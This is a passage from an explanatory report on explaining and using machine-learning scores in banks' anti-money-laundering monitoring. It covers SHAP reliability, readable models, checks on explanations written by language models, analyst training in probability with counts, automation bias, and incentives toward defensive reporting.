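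Different ways of estimating SHAP values can also disagree. *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026) applied two versions of SHAP to a neural network for fraud detection, one designed for such networks and one general-purpose. On 200 observations, the two rankings of features had a correlation of 0.49, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. If a bank used one version and its auditor used the other, the auditor could reasonably conclude that the bank had given the wrong reasons.

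In *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues note that there is no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct. A bank can still test whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour. It can take a few hundred alerts, reset the groups of features named as the main reasons, and compare the fall in the score with the fall after resetting random groups. It should reset whole groups because, if two cash features overlap, resetting only one would leave the score at 0.50 and make a real reason look irrelevant.

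Published tests of faithfulness often measure something else, such as whether an explanation picks out the right laundering ring. Shahbazi and colleagues tested this for their graph model, using 35 illicit transactions in synthetic data. For each one, the explanation method GNNExplainer ranked the surrounding transactions by importance, and the team compared the top-ranked ones with the rest of the ring. They measured overlap as the number of transactions on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average overlap was 21.4% for GNNExplainer, 10.5% for the model's internal attention weights and 1.0% for a random choice.

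That is far better than chance, and an analyst would benefit from seeing a fifth of a ring. But the result measures how well the explanation matches the crime rather than the model. If the model had flagged a transaction for a bad reason, an explanation that accurately gave that reason would score low. The results also varied by type of scheme, from 48% for random patterns of payments to 4% for layered chains, most of which lay outside the part of the network that the method could search.

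### From features to crime risks

A faithful list of features may still be useless to an analyst. At OCBC, the most influential feature overall was the customer's age. *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026) found that SHAP ranked a transaction's value, year and day of the week among the main predictors in its cryptocurrency data. The day of the week gives an analyst nothing to investigate. The paper argues that feature lists fail here because laundering shows up in the relations between transactions, such as one account sending money to many others. The problem is partly the model's inputs. If a bank builds a feature that counts how many new accounts received a customer's money within a day, SHAP can list it, although the analyst would still need a diagram to see where the money went.

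The Wolfsberg Group suggests that banks keep an inventory linking each type of crime to its warning signs and the features that measure them. Some Dutch banks group related features into families, so an analyst reads "abnormal cash patterns over the last three months" instead of "standard deviation of cash deposits". A bank can also count how often each family appears in alerts and how often it leads to a SAR.

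The Dutch Banking Association gives an example explanation for a customer with a score of 0.97. Total cash paid in over three months accounts for 80% of the score, round amounts for 15% and cash withdrawals for 3%. This is easy to read, but it leaves out the starting score, any features that counted in the customer's favour and any interaction between features. An analyst could also mistake the 80% for the probability of a cash crime. In the two-feature example, the same format would show 54% for cash and 46% for transfers. A bank that files these under different crimes would have nowhere to record the combination that caused the alert.

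### Models that people can read directly

Instead of explaining a complicated model afterwards, a bank can build one that staff can read. There are several ways to do this:

- A scorecard gives points for each characteristic and adds them up.
- An additive model replaces the fixed points with a curve for each feature, so that anyone can see how the score changes as cash deposits rise. It can also include a few chosen pairs of features.
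- A monotonic constraint stops the score from falling when a risk feature rises and everything else stays the same. It can apply to a complicated model too, which it makes more predictable but not readable.

A scorecard can reproduce the two-feature model exactly and show the interaction between the features. It starts from odds of 1 to 49 and multiplies them by 5.4 for large cash deposits, by 3.1 for high-risk transfers, and by a further 2.9 if both are present. A customer with both has odds of about 1 to 1, or a score of 0.50. Without the 2.9 multiplier, the score would be 0.26.

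This becomes harder with more features. A model with 280 features has 39,060 pairs of features, so developers must choose which to include. Monotonic constraints also do not suit every feature. At OCBC, having either very few or very many accounts raised a customer's score, and a constraint would have kept the model from capturing one of the two patterns.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of black boxes with explanations added. In her view, an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. She also thinks there is usually little trade-off between accuracy and readability when the data consist of meaningful, well-structured features. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that some US courts use to assess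 the risk of reoffending. A list of three if-then rules, using only age, sex and the number of past offences, predicted rearrest about as accurately.

Defenders of explained black boxes can partly answer her first argument by saying that it applies mainly to methods such as LIME, which approximate the model with a simpler one. TreeSHAP's contributions add up to the score exactly, but the two-feature example shows that such contributions can still mislead.

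Readability is also a matter of degree. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can grasp only about seven rules at once, and warn that even readable models can be hard to understand. A scorecard with 280 overlapping features can be written out in full, but it isn't readable in practice. Readable models also don't always help their users. In experiments by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, published in 2021, people who could see how a simple model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

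The evidence on accuracy mostly supports Rudin's view for ordinary tabular data. Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on twenty public datasets, and concluded in 2025 that there was no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also cite work on credit defaults that constrains a model's logic during training to improve both accuracy and readability. These studies did not examine money laundering, where cases are much rarer and labels much less reliable.

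Readable models may lose more performance when the evidence lies in the network of payments. On Shahbazi and colleagues' synthetic data, average precision across all cut-offs was 65% for the graph model and 38% for gradient boosting with the same basic inputs. Gradient boosting is not readable either, so the gap reflects the value of network information rather than any loss from using a readable model. A readable model could close some of that gap with expert-designed network features. Shahbazi and colleagues cite one such score, GARG-AML, which is designed to detect money split among many accounts. It reportedly matched or beat tree and graph models at low cut-offs without using any labels.

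To learn how much its black-box model adds, a bank has to build a readable model on the same data and compare how many cases each finds in the same number of alerts. Suppose the invented bank's readable model finds 570 cases in 5,000 alerts, 30 fewer than the current model. At €2,500 per missed case, the loss is €75,000, or €15 per alert. If a review takes an hour and costs €50, the readable model would break even if it saved analysts 18 minutes per alert. A smaller saving might still justify the switch if the readable model helps the bank find errors sooner.

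### Explanations written by language models

Many banks that keep a complicated model will be tempted to give its list of features to a language model to turn into prose. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* says institutions are trying this for compliance officers, call-centre staff and relationship managers. The Wolfsberg Group suggests such summaries could also propose the next steps in an investigation.

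OCBC first gave analysts charts of SHAP values, which they found slow to interpret. It now sends a language model the ten largest contributions for each customer, with instructions to cite only those features and not to speculate. Instead of a feature name full of abbreviations and a contribution of +0.34, the analyst might read about "a sudden spike in inflows" compared with the account's usual level. Analysts said the text made alerts easier to sort and drew their attention to non-transaction warning signs they did not normally monitor, but nobody measured whether they made better decisions.

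The language model receives only the list of contributions, not the calculation that produced the score. If the list hides an interaction between features, the explanation can only omit it or describe it without evidence. A list of ten features may also leave much of a score unexplained, since the 15 most important features made up only about 46% of all contributions across OCBC's test customers.

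Zhang and colleagues tested three language models on 20 alerts. Evaluators who did not know which model had written each explanation rated it from 1 to 5, and the models averaged 4.20, 3.65 and 2.55 for factual accuracy. The most common errors were misreading the ratio of money in to money out and exaggerating contributions to the score, occasionally tenfold. A tenfold error would turn a contribution of +0.34, which multiplies the odds by 1.4, into +3.4, which multiplies them by 30. All 20 alerts concerned confirmed money mules, so the test did not show how persuasive the explanations would be about innocent customers.

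*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) suggests that innocent customers may be at particular risk from inaccurate explanations. The study compared several language models' explanations with the SHAP values they were supposed to describe. Every model stated at least 90% of the features' values correctly on every dataset, but two small models got the direction of a feature's effect right only 71–76% of the time. Across the study, 86% of direction errors presented a feature that had counted in a person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision.

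The paper identifies two causes. Sometimes the explanation followed the language model's expectations instead of the data. In a German credit dataset, for example, having no current account counted in applicants' favour, although it sounds like a bad sign. In other cases the language model misrepresented the facts to fit the decision. In monitoring, the equivalent would be a text that lists a customer's regular tax payments as a warning sign when they had lowered the score. The larger language models made fewer such errors, so a bank should not choose a model on cost alone.

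Software can easily catch most of these errors. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) extracts the rank, direction and value of every feature from the finished text and compares them with the SHAP table. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026), which concerns education, adds an arithmetic check. The starting score, the cited contributions and a stated remainder must add up to the final score, and every number in the text must come from the table. In the two-feature example, a text that listed the transfers' contribution as 0.40 would fail, because 0.02 + 0.26 + 0.40 is 0.68.

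These checks compare the text with the table, so they cannot catch a mistake in the table. A text that correctly reported 0.26 and 0.22 would pass and still leave the analyst unaware that the alert depends on both features. To prevent this, the bank should add the counterfactual scores to the table before the language model sees it. The bank should also reject sentences that go beyond the table, such as a remark that the pattern is typical of drug dealing. If the analyst copies that remark into a SAR, the bank will be making an accusation without evidence.

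A fixed template would avoid most of these problems. It can produce a sentence such as "Cash deposits of €38,000 over three months, against a usual €9,000, raised the score" without a language model, and with the same wording each time. Templates are duller and cannot connect several facts into a narrative, but a bank should compare its language model with a template before deciding that it needs the model.

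### Do explanations improve decisions?

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reports the most relevant experiment, in which three professional fraud analysts at a large online retailer reviewed real past transactions. The output of the retailer's model had been too uncertain to decide these transactions automatically, and about 15% were fraudulent. The analysts could approve, decline or escalate each one, and they reviewed 500 under each condition. Two conditions were placebos, whose "explanations" showed random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in a transaction's time stamp.

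| What analysts saw besides the transaction | Revenue lost to errors | Average time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.5% | 79 seconds |
| Score | 8.9% | 51 seconds |
| Score and TreeSHAP explanation | 9.7% | 67 seconds |
| Score and LIME explanation | 11.6% | 58 seconds |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56 seconds |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 seconds |

The times include a ten-minute penalty for every case that the analysts escalated. The score made the analysts faster, but the real explanations, taken together, slowed them down again. Lost revenue with the explanations was not statistically significantly different from lost revenue with the score alone, so the real explanations did no better than the placebos. Yet the analysts were sure of their decision 36% of the time with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone.

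An earlier study by Jesus and colleagues, with the same analysts and retailer, found that explanations improved accuracy. But half of its transactions were fraudulent, and it treated all errors as equally costly. The later study's design is closer to real work, but with three analysts and about 75 frauds per condition, it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The analysts also saw the conditions in a fixed order and seem to have got better at ignoring explanations over time.

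Explanations in prose have not done better. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) recruited 320 people online to judge whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Some saw only a language model's prediction, while others also saw its explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations did not change participants' accuracy. Participants followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation, but this increase was at least as large when the prediction was wrong as when it was right. These were amateurs making quick guesses, so professional analysts with a full case file may behave differently.

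Explanations have helped people in some experiments. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier studies and found that all three types of explanation reliably helped people detect deceptive texts. They did little for people judging whether a text was positive or negative, because they contained little that readers had not already noticed. This may also explain the fraud analysts' results, since the analysts could already see the transaction.

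If so, an explanation is most likely to help an analyst when it reveals something hard to find in the file, such as a link to an account that another customer controls. A reminder that cash deposits were high will add little. In a study of software that predicts how business processes will turn out, *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) found that counterfactuals improved people's performance, but that people preferred rule-based explanations, which they found easiest to understand. A bank that chooses a format by asking analysts which they prefer may therefore choose the wrong one. It would learn more by showing analysts an explanation for some alerts and only the score for others, then comparing their decisions after a second, independent review.

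A bank needs explanations to find faults in the model and to show an auditor why a customer triggered an alert, whether or not the explanations also help analysts make better decisions.

### What supervisors could accept without a full explanation

For some models, even a careful bank will not be able to pass all five tests. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing in their own names rather than the BIS's, suggest what supervisors could require of financial firms' models in general. For critical activities, a firm would need either a readable model or sufficiently informative explanations of a complicated one, probably from several methods. The standard would depend on how much harm the model's use could do, and developers would have to justify a complicated model by comparing it with simpler ones in a variety of scenarios.

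Their more controversial proposal is an exemption for models that fall short of the standard. It would apply only if the gap is limited and the model is "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. In return, the bank would accept safeguards:

- frequent tests of whether the model gives stable and repeatable results, some of them by outsiders;
- continuous monitoring of its output, with stronger data controls and human oversight;
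- automatic "circuit breakers" that stop the model in extreme or unexpected conditions;
- for uses with a large potential impact, readiness to stop using the model quickly if serious flaws appear.

This seems a reasonable compromise, because banning hard-to-explain models would let more crime go undetected. But it would be difficult to apply to transaction monitoring, because estimates of recall are so uncertain that few models could meet the standard of "unambiguously". A circuit breaker would also be of little use to a bank that had not kept its old rules ready to take over.

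For models that calculate capital, the paper suggests allowing complicated methods only for some exposures, or setting a minimum for the result. A bank could set a similar minimum for monitoring by keeping a few rules running regardless of the model's score, as the invented bank does for structuring and terrorist financing.

How much explanation a supervisor should demand could also depend on what happens after scoring. When a model raises an alert, an analyst reviews the customer and has to find reasons for suspicion in the facts, so a weak explanation wastes the analyst's time but does not by itself lead to a SAR. When a triage model closes an alert, nobody looks for reasons afterwards. The case for an exemption is therefore weaker for models that close alerts than for models that raise them.

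### What each reader needs

The Dutch Banking Association matches explanations to the people who use them. It puts validators and supervisors in the same group, since both need technical documentation, but they have different jobs:

| Reader | What they need to find out | What the bank should provide |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Why this customer has an alert and where to look first | A few reasons in plain words, links to the payments behind them, the features that lowered the score and a counterfactual |
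| Model owner | Which crimes the model covers, and why it raises some alerts and not others | The inventory of crimes and features, and the share of alerts that led to a SAR for each reason |
| Validator | Whether the explanations are true | The code, stored inputs and reference group, and the results of the five tests |
| Supervisor | Whether the bank has good grounds to rely on the model for this purpose | The comparison with a readable model, the known limits and any case the supervisor picks, reconstructed from the records |

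The analyst's explanation should be the shortest, but it has to come from the same stored calculation as the validator's. If a language model writes one and a data scientist later produces the other with a different method, the two may differ, and the bank will be unable to establish which reason applied at the time.

The fraud analysts whom Amarasinghe and colleagues interviewed wanted to know how the highlighted features compared with past decisions; they did not ask for more detailed contributions. They also wanted the screen to show the relevant parts of the transaction first, so that they did not have to scan all of it. For a laundering alert, this could mean opening the file at the four deposits and the transfer that followed them.

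## Training analysts and managers to work with probabilities

A model's alert comes from what the Wolfsberg Group calls "a confluence of factors and trends", whereas an alert from the cash rule has a single trigger. The group wants banks to train their investigators for this difference as part of the switch. Managers and auditors need training too, because the model will be wrong about someone every day and they decide how the bank reacts.

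### What each group has to do differently

An analyst should first list the signals behind the score and ask whether one ordinary explanation covers all of them. Large cash deposits, round amounts and a first transfer abroad might come from a builder who has started buying tiles from Italy. At the invented bank, 88 of every 100 model alerts are not investigation-worthy, so an innocent explanation is usually true. The analyst still has to check it against invoices, the bank's file or what the customer says, because launderers often have plausible explanations too.

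The analyst then has to write a conclusion that would make sense to someone who has never seen the score. For example, the analyst might write that the customer paid in €38,000 in eleven deposits over two weeks, sent nearly all of it to two accounts opened that month, and had no documents for the car sale that supposedly explained the money. Writing that the model scored the customer at 0.93 is not enough, because a score is not a reason for suspicion. If the analyst cannot write such a conclusion, either the review is unfinished or the analyst has found nothing suspicious.

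Analysts also have to stop treating a high score as proof of guilt, since even a calibrated 0.90 is not a probability of crime. A low score does not clear a customer either. It reflects only the model's features, so it is not a reason to dismiss a branch employee's report that a customer came in with a stranger who did all the talking.

Managers have to accept a stated rate of missed cases before the first one embarrasses them. The Wolfsberg Group says senior management must accept any change in risk appetite before a bank makes the switch. The invented bank's model misses 400 cases a year, and sooner or later the newspapers will report one. A manager who signed the policy without understanding that figure will probably demand a new rule to catch that customer, and after a few such rules the bank will have rebuilt its old system. It would be better to ask whether the case belongs to a group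 that the model keeps missing, and whether anyone at the bank already had grounds for suspicion.

Compliance and audit staff are used to judging single files, and they still have to, because an analyst who ignored clear evidence may have broken the law whatever the overall error rate. But one bad file does not show that the system is broken. Suppose the bank tolerates mistakes in 1% of closed alerts, and an auditor re-examines 100 and finds three mistakes. If the true rate is exactly 1%, a sample of 100 will contain three or more mistakes about 8% of the time, so the result justifies a larger sample but does not prove that the controls have failed. A sample of 100 with no mistakes would also prove little, since the true rate could still be about 3%.

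### Teaching probability with counts

Most people are bad at combining a base rate with a test result when the figures are given as percentages. In a standard problem, 1% of women at a screening have breast cancer, 80% of those with cancer test positive, and so do 9.6% of those without it. A woman who tests positive has about an 8% chance of having cancer, but in one early study 95 of 100 physicians gave answers roughly ten times too high.

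The German psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage showed in 1995 that people reason about probabilities more accurately when given natural frequencies, which are whole-number counts that show the base rate. For example, if 10 of 1,000 women have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive along with 95 of the other 990, then 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reviews a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, along with later work. The meta-analysis found that using natural frequencies raises the share of correct answers from about 4% to 24%. Adding a diagram to the counts raises it to 47%.

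About three-quarters of people still fail to solve Bayesian reasoning problems when given counts alone. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) found in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* that many of them convert the counts back into percentages and then can't reach the answer.

Training helps more. Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer reported the best-known experiment in 2001. One group learned to turn probabilities into counts using grids and tree diagrams, while another learned to put the probabilities into Bayes' rule. Both then solved problems stated in probabilities. According to *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, the share of correct answers rose from 10% to 90% in the first group and from 0% to about 65% in the second. Five weeks later, the first group was still at 90% and the second had fallen to about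 20%.

Most later studies also found that counts are easier to remember, though the gap varies. Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage gave medical students a one-hour class, and two months later 47% of those taught with counts solved the test problem, compared with 16% of those taught the formula. In *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*, Ruscio taught each of 113 students by one of four methods. All four groups did equally well at first, but the group that learned the formula had fallen behind after four weeks.

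Other results suggest that counts are not inherently better for teaching. Fenwick and colleagues describe a study of South Korean medical students in which counts and the formula both produced about 86% correct answers, and students who already knew the formula often did as well or better with it. Sirota and colleagues found no difference between training in chances and training in counts when both came with a diagram, which suggests that learners mainly need to see how the groups fit inside each other. Motivation also matters. When Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer paid people in the formula group for correct answers, their scores stayed at about 70%, partly because some of them practised.

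The most important study for a bank is a replication, *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, which found that an hour of training improved people's answers to problems stated in probabilities, but only to about the level that untrained people reached when given the counts directly. Showing "about 12 in 100" on the analyst's screen is therefore at least as important as teaching analysts to convert 0.12 themselves.

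The closest test on professionals involved intelligence analysts. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, gave 43 trainees at a Canadian military school eight problems before and eight after a short tutorial with frequency trees. For each problem, they estimated the chance that a person belonged to group A and the chance that the person belonged to group B. The two should add up to 1, and the average sum rose from 0.91 to 0.99. The share of trainees who always chose the group they had rated as more likely rose from 53% to 83%. Trainees on the senior course started out no more accurate than the others, so experience alone had not made them more accurate.

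The study had no control group, and Mandel tested the trainees straight after the lesson, so some of the gain may have come from practice and some may have faded later. The two groups were also always the same size, so the trainees never had to deal with a low base rate, which is the main difficulty in monitoring.

The choice of diagram also seems to matter. In a trial with 515 law and medical students, all four courses improved performance, but students already good at mathematics gained more. *Probability training preventing errors of reasoning in medicine and law*, a summary from LMU Munich, reports that the best method was a double tree, which splits the same people first by what is true of them and then by what the evidence shows. The probability trees common in schools helped only students with advanced mathematics. A bank whose analysts come from law, policing and branch work should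 probably avoid formulas.

Analysts can use counting to add one or two new facts to a score, but they cannot rebuild the score by hand. A tree that covered 20 pieces of evidence would need more than two million counts.

### An exercise: 12 in 100

In an exercise that takes about fifteen minutes, the trainee receives a file with a score of 0.12 and one new fact: the money came from accounts opened in the past month. The trainer explains that, among alerts with this score, this is true of half of those worth investigating and one in eight of the others. (These figures are invented.) The trainee then estimates how likely it is that this customer is worth investigating.

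Many people will answer 50%. They have confused the share of investigation-worthy cases that show the pattern with the share of cases showing the pattern that are investigation-worthy, a mistake that Mandel calls the inverse fallacy. To avoid it, the trainee restates the score as "of 100 customers like this one, about 12 are worth investigating and 88 are not", then sorts all 100:

| | New accounts | No new accounts | Total |
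|---|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Not worth investigating | 11 | 77 | 88 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The answer is 6 out of 17, or 35%. The trainee should also work out the opposite probability, 11 out of 17, and check that the two add up to 100%. The fact has tripled the probability, but the customer still probably has an innocent explanation.

The trainer then asks about a customer with the same score and no new accounts. The chance for this customer is 6 out of 83, or 7%, which is lower than before but well above the bank's 2% cut-off. An analyst would be closing the file too soon if they did so because the suspicious pattern was missing.

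Finally, the trainee writes two sentences on what to check next, without using any numbers from the table. This keeps the arithmetic out of the report, where readers might mistake it for proof.

### Relying on the model too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They corrected its mistakes less often when a correction took extra effort or when they had a more favourable view of AI. The design of an analyst's screen will therefore influence decisions if closing an alert takes one click and escalating it takes a twenty-field form, or the reverse.

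Professionals seem less prone to automation bias than the volunteers in most experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. The effect was much weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own work. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which used easy identification tasks, cadets at the US military academy followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the general public. The cadets may have differed from the public in many ways besides their training.

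Experts still make these mistakes. The pathologists and other medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their answer. In 560 assessments they reversed their judgement 67 times, and 38 of those reversals turned a right answer into a wrong one. Time pressure made such errors larger but not more common.

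Two studies of work closer to compliance are more encouraging. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people used AI recommendations to check whether court cases met a list of legal requirements. They caught most of the wrong recommendations and gained more from the correct ones than they lost from those they missed. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) tested 14 analysts at two securities regulators on finding companies that exaggerate their use of AI. Those who received reports linking each doubtful claim to evidence detected 28 percentage points more of the true cases and worked 43% faster, with no significant change in false alarms. The analysts valued the evidence on individual claims more than the verdict on the whole document.

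Fourteen people is a small sample, and the comparison group had neither the verdict nor the evidence, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two. But the result fits the earlier finding that explanations help when they reveal something hard to find in the file.

Advice can also make people too quick to decide. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), an experiment with 843 participants, found that access to AI advice cut the share of questions on which people withheld judgement by 30 percentage points. Their accuracy fell by 17 points, or by about 11 when something was at stake. Analysts often need to withhold judgement until a customer has answered a question, so the bank should give them a "more information needed" option and not penalise them for using it.

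### Giving up on the model too soon

People can also trust an algorithm too little, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They forgave the human's errors more easily than the algorithm's.

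Bank analysts see the model's errors all day. Each of the invented bank's three analysts reviews about 1,700 alerts a year. If 12 in 100 are worth investigating, each analyst should expect about fifteen runs of twenty or more false alerts in a row each year. An analyst who does not know this will take the first run as proof that the model has failed, and may start closing alerts without reading them. Trainers can show new staff a simulated year of alerts so that they know how bad a normal week can be.

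Training files should also keep the natural mix of cases. Trainers like to use interesting cases, so much classroom material contains far too many true positives, as did the fraud experiment that Amarasinghe and colleagues set out to improve. An analyst who has practised on files where half the customers are launderers will overestimate how many real alerts involve laundering. Some files should give a persuasive explanation for suspecting a customer who is innocent. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* reports that an AI agent's coherent reasons for overruling a fraud model were a source of misplaced confidence, and suggests treating trust in a system's output separately from trust in its explanations.

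Analysts may not learn when to believe the model. Karataev (2026), in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks*, argues plausibly that success increasingly depends on recognising when not to trust machine output. But *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reports that people lack this skill. The study analysed more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When the AI was right and a person's first judgement was wrong, the person switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time.

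Analysts may also find it harder to practise working with probabilities. Revolut's US chief executive said in American Banker's *AI beats humans at transaction monitoring, Revolut US CEO says* that AI reviews transactions significantly better than people do, and that the company's reviewers now look into much more complex cases. He has an interest in saying so, but if other banks also leave the easy cases to AI, their new analysts will no longer learn on them.

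### Whether to show the score first

If people cannot tell good advice from bad, a bank can have them make their own decision before they see the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that this order reduces over-reliance on AI. However, people then tend to stick to their own view, even when the AI is right.

Berger and colleagues tested a way around this in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, the decision stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. This method outperformed showing people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 4.5 percentage points on average. When the AI was right, the second person sided with it 71% of the time, about twice as often as people who saw its advice changed their minds. But when the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time,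 compared with 80% for people who saw the advice. The method still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

A bank cannot simply copy this method, because every alert is in a sense the model's "yes". At the invented bank that "yes" is wrong 88% of the time, so a second analyst would have to review nearly everything. The method makes more sense for high-scoring alerts. Suppose 300 of the 5,000 alerts score 0.50 or more, 210 of these are worth investigating, and analysts wrongly close one in ten of all alerts worth investigating. They would close 111 of the high-scoring alerts, 21 of them wrongly. A second review of these 111 would cost €5,550, and if it caught two-thirds of the mistakes, it would save 14 cases worth €35,000 in total. Reviewing all 4,460 closed alerts would cost €223,000 and save about 40 cases worth €100,000 in total.

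Hiding the score also leaves analysts without a starting probability, which they need to judge how much a new fact matters. Without one, they will probably guess too high. The bank could solve this by showing the average for all alerts, 12 in 100, together with the payments behind the alert. The analyst would record a provisional view and the reasons for it before seeing the customer's own score. If the view and the score differ widely, the analyst should look for a fact missing from the model's data or a signal they overlooked.

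In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people a model's top two answers raised their accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9% on questions the model had got right, but made no significant difference on the others. Asking people to solve parts of each question without seeing the model's answers avoided this imbalance, but their accuracy on the questions the model had got right was only 35.8%. A bank should therefore try showing analysts the model's score before and after they make their own assessment, using similar alerts, and compare the resulting decisions after a second review.

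### How analysts' decisions train the next model

The Dutch Banking Association describes a feedback loop in which the bank uses analysts' outcomes as labels to monitor and retrain its model. Careless closures can therefore do lasting damage. Suppose 3% of customers with a certain pattern are worth investigating, just above the 2% cut-off. If hurried analysts wrongly close half of the cases worth investigating, the recorded rate will be 1.5%. A model retrained on those records will score the pattern below the cut-off and stop raising alerts on it. Analysts will then rarely see such customers, so they will have little chance to correct the mistake.

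Showing analysts the model's scores can also distort the labels used to retrain it. If analysts escalate doubtful cases with high scores and close equally doubtful ones with low scores, the labels partly record the scores themselves. The model will then appear to become more accurate, and retraining will push its scores closer to 0 or 1, even though analysts have learned nothing new about the customers.

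The association recommends that experienced analysts re-examine samples of alerts, and reports that staff randomly check alerts that models close automatically. These checks work best if the second reviewer, who may otherwise defer to a colleague, sees neither the score nor the first decision. Mixing the below-the-line sample into the normal queue keeps analysts from assuming that every file there has a high score. If the bank also adds old cases with well-established outcomes, it can measure how often each team misses something.

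Such samples give only rough figures. If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen closures and find four mistakes, the best estimate for all 4,460 is about 60, but the number could be from about 16 to 150. This is enough to notice a serious problem, but not to rank individual analysts. The bank should also correct the labels of the mistakes it finds. Where two careful reviewers still disagree, it can leave the case out of the training data or give it less weight rather than force it into "suspicious" or "not suspicious".

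### Why staff may stay cautious anyway

Training will change little if staff are better off ignoring it. An analyst who closes an alert that later proves serious may lose their job or face an investigation, while one who escalates an innocent customer usually loses only some time. The formula for the cut-off applies here too, using the analyst's own losses. If an unnecessary escalation takes an analyst one hour, and a missed case feels as bad as losing 500 hours of work, the analyst is better off escalating every customer with more than a 0.2% chance of being worth investigating. The customer whose house-sale papers matched the deposit had a 0.9% chance, so this analyst would escalate that case too.

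The law also encourages staff to report when in doubt. In Britain, an employee in a regulated business who fails to report despite having reasonable grounds for suspicion can go to prison for up to five years. US law protects banks and their staff from customers' lawsuits over the reports they file, but gives no similar protection when they decide not to file. Managers face personal risk as well. In 2020 FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, a former chief operational risk officer at U.S. Bank, $450,000 over the bank's failures, including its caps on alerts.

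In defensive reporting, a bank files a report more to protect itself than to inform the authorities. The economist Előd Takáts compared this to crying wolf in a 2011 paper. In his model, very high fines for failing to report lead banks to report so much that the authorities can no longer pick out the important cases. Defensive reports also make poor labels, because a scoring model trained on them learns what worries analysts. The Wolfsberg Group suggests grading past reports to separate the strong ones from the defensive ones, then using the grades to train the scoring model. This should help if the graders apply a written standard.

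Some incentives reward haste instead. At the online retailer that Amarasinghe and colleagues studied, analysts' performance depended on speed as well as correct decisions, and many banks set targets for how many alerts an analyst should close. Under both pressures, an analyst will tend to escalate anything that looks alarming and close the rest quickly, which is close to deciding by the score alone.

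A bank cannot remove its staff's legal liability, but it controls how it rewards and punishes them. It can judge an analyst's decision to close an alert by what the analyst knew and wrote down at the time, and state in writing that it will not punish anyone for a reasonable decision that turned out badly. It can count both unnecessary escalations and missed cases as errors. When a customer who scored below the cut-off turns out to be a launderer, the bank should hold the person who approved the cut-off responsible, because no analyst saw the file.

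## Acting against a customer on the strength of a score

An alert can lead to a review, a SAR or the loss of the customer's account. These outcomes harm an innocent customer to very different degrees, so they need different strengths of evidence.

### Why one cut-off cannot serve three acts

A review costs the hypothetical bank €50, and the customer often never hears about it, so a 2% chance of finding something is enough to justify one. Whether to file a SAR depends on the legal test of suspicion, whatever the score.

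Closing an account can leave an innocent customer unable to receive wages or pay rent. Let *H* be that harm, *B* the benefit of closing a real launderer's account, and *p* the probability that the customer is laundering money. Closure makes sense only when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, or:

*p* > *H*/(*H* + *B*)

If *H* is €20,000 and *B* is €5,000, the bank needs to be at least 80% sure. *B* is smaller than the full harm of the laundering, because a launderer can move to another bank and the police may prefer to watch an account that stays open.

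The model's score predicts whether the bank would report the customer, so it is not *p*. If half of reported customers launder money, as in the earlier example, even a customer who scores 1.00 has only a 50% chance of being a launderer, so no score alone could justify closing an account.

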